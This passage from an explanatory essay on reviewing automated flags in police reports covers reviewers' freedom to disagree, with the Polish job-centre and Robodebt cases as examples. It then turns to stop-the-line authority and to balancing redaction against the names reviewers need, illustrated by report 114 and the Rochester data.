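Reviewers also need permission to disagree. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could change a person's group, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent people debt notices based on automated income comparisons, many staff approved notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. A police department that wants honest reviews therefore shouldn't judge reviewers by how many flags they clear in a day.

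A reviewer who finds a fault that affects many reports should be able to stop the system. The EDPS checklist calls this "stop-the-line" authority and recommends that reviewers be able to use it without fear of punishment. In the case of report 114, the sergeant could freeze every entry in which the software had filled in the writer's name. A mistaken stop would delay real warnings, so a senior person should quickly decide whether to restart the system.

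### Redaction and the names a reviewer needs

The procedure for report 114 depends on knowing that [PERSON_2] is Lee, which redaction is meant to hide. The EDPS checklist recommends masking sensitive data that a reviewer doesn't strictly need. This is difficult when the reviewer has to work out who "he" is, because "he" could be the suspect, the victim or Cole, and the reviewer can't know in advance whose identity will matter.

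One solution is to divide the work and give the reader who hasn't seen the flag a redacted copy with labels such as [OFFICER_1] and [OFFICER_2]. This reader can judge whether the text makes clear who acted, but can't favour Park over Lee. These labels are more useful than [PERSON_2], which hides even that Lee is a police officer. But in a small department, a colleague may still recognise the incident or the writing style.

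A reader of the redacted copy can't tell whether the software has attached a label to the wrong person, so someone else must compare the labels with the original report. Rochester's log of placeholders and its map from labels to people could help with this check. The reviewer could start with the names of people who might have taken part in the flagged event and reveal others only if needed. The system should record each name the reviewer reveals and why. The log and the map need as much protection as the original reports, because someone could use them together to undo the redaction.

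Outside auditors are the least likely to share the department's assumptions, but also the least likely to see names. Srbinovska and colleagues keep the Rochester reports in a secure computing environment and don't publish them. An auditor with only the redacted text can confirm that the last sentence of report 114 names nobody. The auditor would need the original report to check that an entry about Lee concerns Lee, which would mean working inside the secure system under the same confidentiality rules as the department's staff.
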